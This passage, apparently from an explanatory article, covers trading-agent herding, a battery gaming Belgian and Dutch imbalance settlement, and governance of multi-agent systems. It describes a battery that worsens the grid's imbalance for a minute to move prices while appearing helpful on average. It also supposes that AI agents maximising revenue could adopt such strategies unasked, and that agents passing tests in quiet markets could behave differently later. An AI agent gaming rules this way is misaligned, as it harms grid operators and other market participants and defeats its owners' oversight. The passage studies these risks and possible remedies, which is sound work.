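where $\lambda$ is how far a trade moves the price, $h$ is the size of the herd, $q$ is the probability that the price keeps moving in the same direction, and $\kappa$ is the fee.

Each additional rider makes the price more likely to keep going, which raises $q$ and makes riding more attractive to the rest. In Aldridge's example, the herd size is 0.3, the price impact is 1 and the fee is 0.2. If nobody rides, $q$ is 0.618, and a ride would lose about 0.015 after the fee. If everyone rides, $q$ is 0.721, and each ride earns about 0.016.

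Learning increases the share of riders if they start out as more than about 21% of the traders, and reduces it if they start below that. In simulations, a starting share of 15% fell to under 1%, while a starting share of 40% rose to 98%. Runs of falling prices lasted an average of 3.6 periods with everyone riding, compared with 2.6 with the herd alone. A trader that passed a test in a quiet market by staying out could therefore join the herd in a busier one without any change to its program.

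Trading against the herd is never profitable in this model. A trader who does so pays the same fee as one who follows the herd and loses what the follower gains, so no fee that applies equally to everyone can make it worthwhile. Someone has to pay traders to take the other side. Aldridge adds market makers who earn a margin for doing so, and they shorten the runs. But if the followers' capital grows past 0.51, all the market makers leave at once, and they return only after it falls below 0.21. A grid operator similarly pays for reserves rather than relying on someone to find it profitable to help.

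The theorem assumes that the market has no outside anchor, but the imbalance price rewards companies for countering an imbalance, and the language-model traders in the earlier simulation mostly pushed the price towards a value they could estimate. Aldridge's traders are also mathematical learners, not language models. Hourly data for three cryptocurrencies showed no overall tendency for prices to keep moving in the same direction, so the result shows what could happen rather than what markets are doing now.

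### A battery that follows the rules and games the price

Some parties understand the rules well and use them against their purpose. In *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms*, Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues (2025) looked for ways a 10-megawatt battery could do this in Belgium and the Netherlands. In both countries, the reserves used from minute to minute determine the imbalance price, but a company pays or earns according to its average imbalance over the quarter-hour. The battery can therefore worsen the grid's imbalance for a minute, move the price in its favour, and still appear helpful on average.

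On the evening of 25 March 2023, the Belgian grid had a small surplus. In the researchers' calculation, the battery charged at an average of 2.6 megawatts, which helped reduce the surplus. The most profitable plan was to charge in every minute except the seventh, when the operator was already using the most reserves for this. In that minute, the battery discharged at full power, so the operator had to accept more extreme offers, which moved the price from −85 to −351 euros per megawatt-hour. A company earns money by taking extra power when the price is negative, so the battery earned about four times as much for the same energy.

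In one Dutch example, the battery worsened the imbalance in almost every minute, and the rules still rewarded it. In another, it paused whenever the grid was nearly balanced, which kept the quarter-hour from falling under dual pricing and left it about 550 euros better off than running steadily.

The researchers chose these quarter-hours as illustrations and assumed that the owner knew every imbalance and offer in advance. The study therefore shows that such gaming is possible, but it doesn't show whether companies do it or how much they could earn with real forecasts. The suggested remedies are to settle accounts every five minutes or to consider how many minutes a company spent helping. Both change the rule, because a battery that charges and discharges exactly as its owner asks would pass a technical test.

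Grid operators already have to deal with strategic behaviour, so it isn't a weakness specific to AI agents. AI agents could make it more common if an agent told only to maximise revenue adopts such a strategy without its owner seeking one. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes herding and unspoken collusion between trading agents in its hypothetical smart-grid scenarios.

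### Who could act as the operator?

Every remedy so far needs someone who can set a limit and refuse an agent that ignores it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian Government, sorts deployments by the rules their agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept its rules. Open environments have no central authority. The table applies these categories to shared servers, markets and the internet.

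| Setting | Form of governance | Who can refuse an agent | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform running only its own agents | Singular | The provider | Load from other platforms |
| Cloud platform with customers' agents | Federated | The provider, at the entrance to its servers | Customers' models and instructions |
| Exchange | Federated | The exchange, by rejecting orders or suspending a member | Trading elsewhere |
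| Open internet | Open | Each website, for itself | The fleet as a whole |

A single cloud platform is a simple case only while the provider owns all the agents. Once customers bring their own, the provider can't inspect or rewrite every prompt. It can still require a test before an agent joins, limit the total number of moves and refuse requests that exceed the limit. A grid operator is in a similar position because it doesn't own the power stations either. The grid is a federated system in which many owners follow one grid code and the operator can disconnect them.

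An exchange has similar powers over its members. It sees their orders as they arrive and can reject them automatically. However, the same agents may trade on several exchanges, and stability depends on their combined response. An exchange that imposed a strict limit alone might lose business to the others, so a regulator would probably have to set a common limit.

On the open internet, a website can limit the requests it accepts to protect itself. The rejected agents may then all move to another site, and nobody is responsible for the total across sites. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent's identity is often temporary. An agent that one site refuses could return under another name, unless sites share a reliable register of agents and the people responsible for them. Consumers can also start an agent without the approval that a company's risk department would require. Anyone applying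 a stability limit here would first have to find out how many agents there are.

Even a willing operator needs to act quickly. The 2026 report warns that a failure among agents can spread faster than a person can intervene, so software must be able to refuse automatically, much as relays disconnect parts of a grid. Someone must also be accountable for each agent, since the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter the agent itself.

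There may still be time to write the rules before companies commonly connect different agents to one another. In conversations with industry in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely did this by design. Most agents worked on internal tasks or in narrow roles with customers, though they could already meet in shared documents, calendars and code. Grid regulators often acted at a later stage, as with Virginia's data centres and Germany's solar installations. An AI agent can be updated without a technician's visit, but its owner has to agree to the update or be required to make it.
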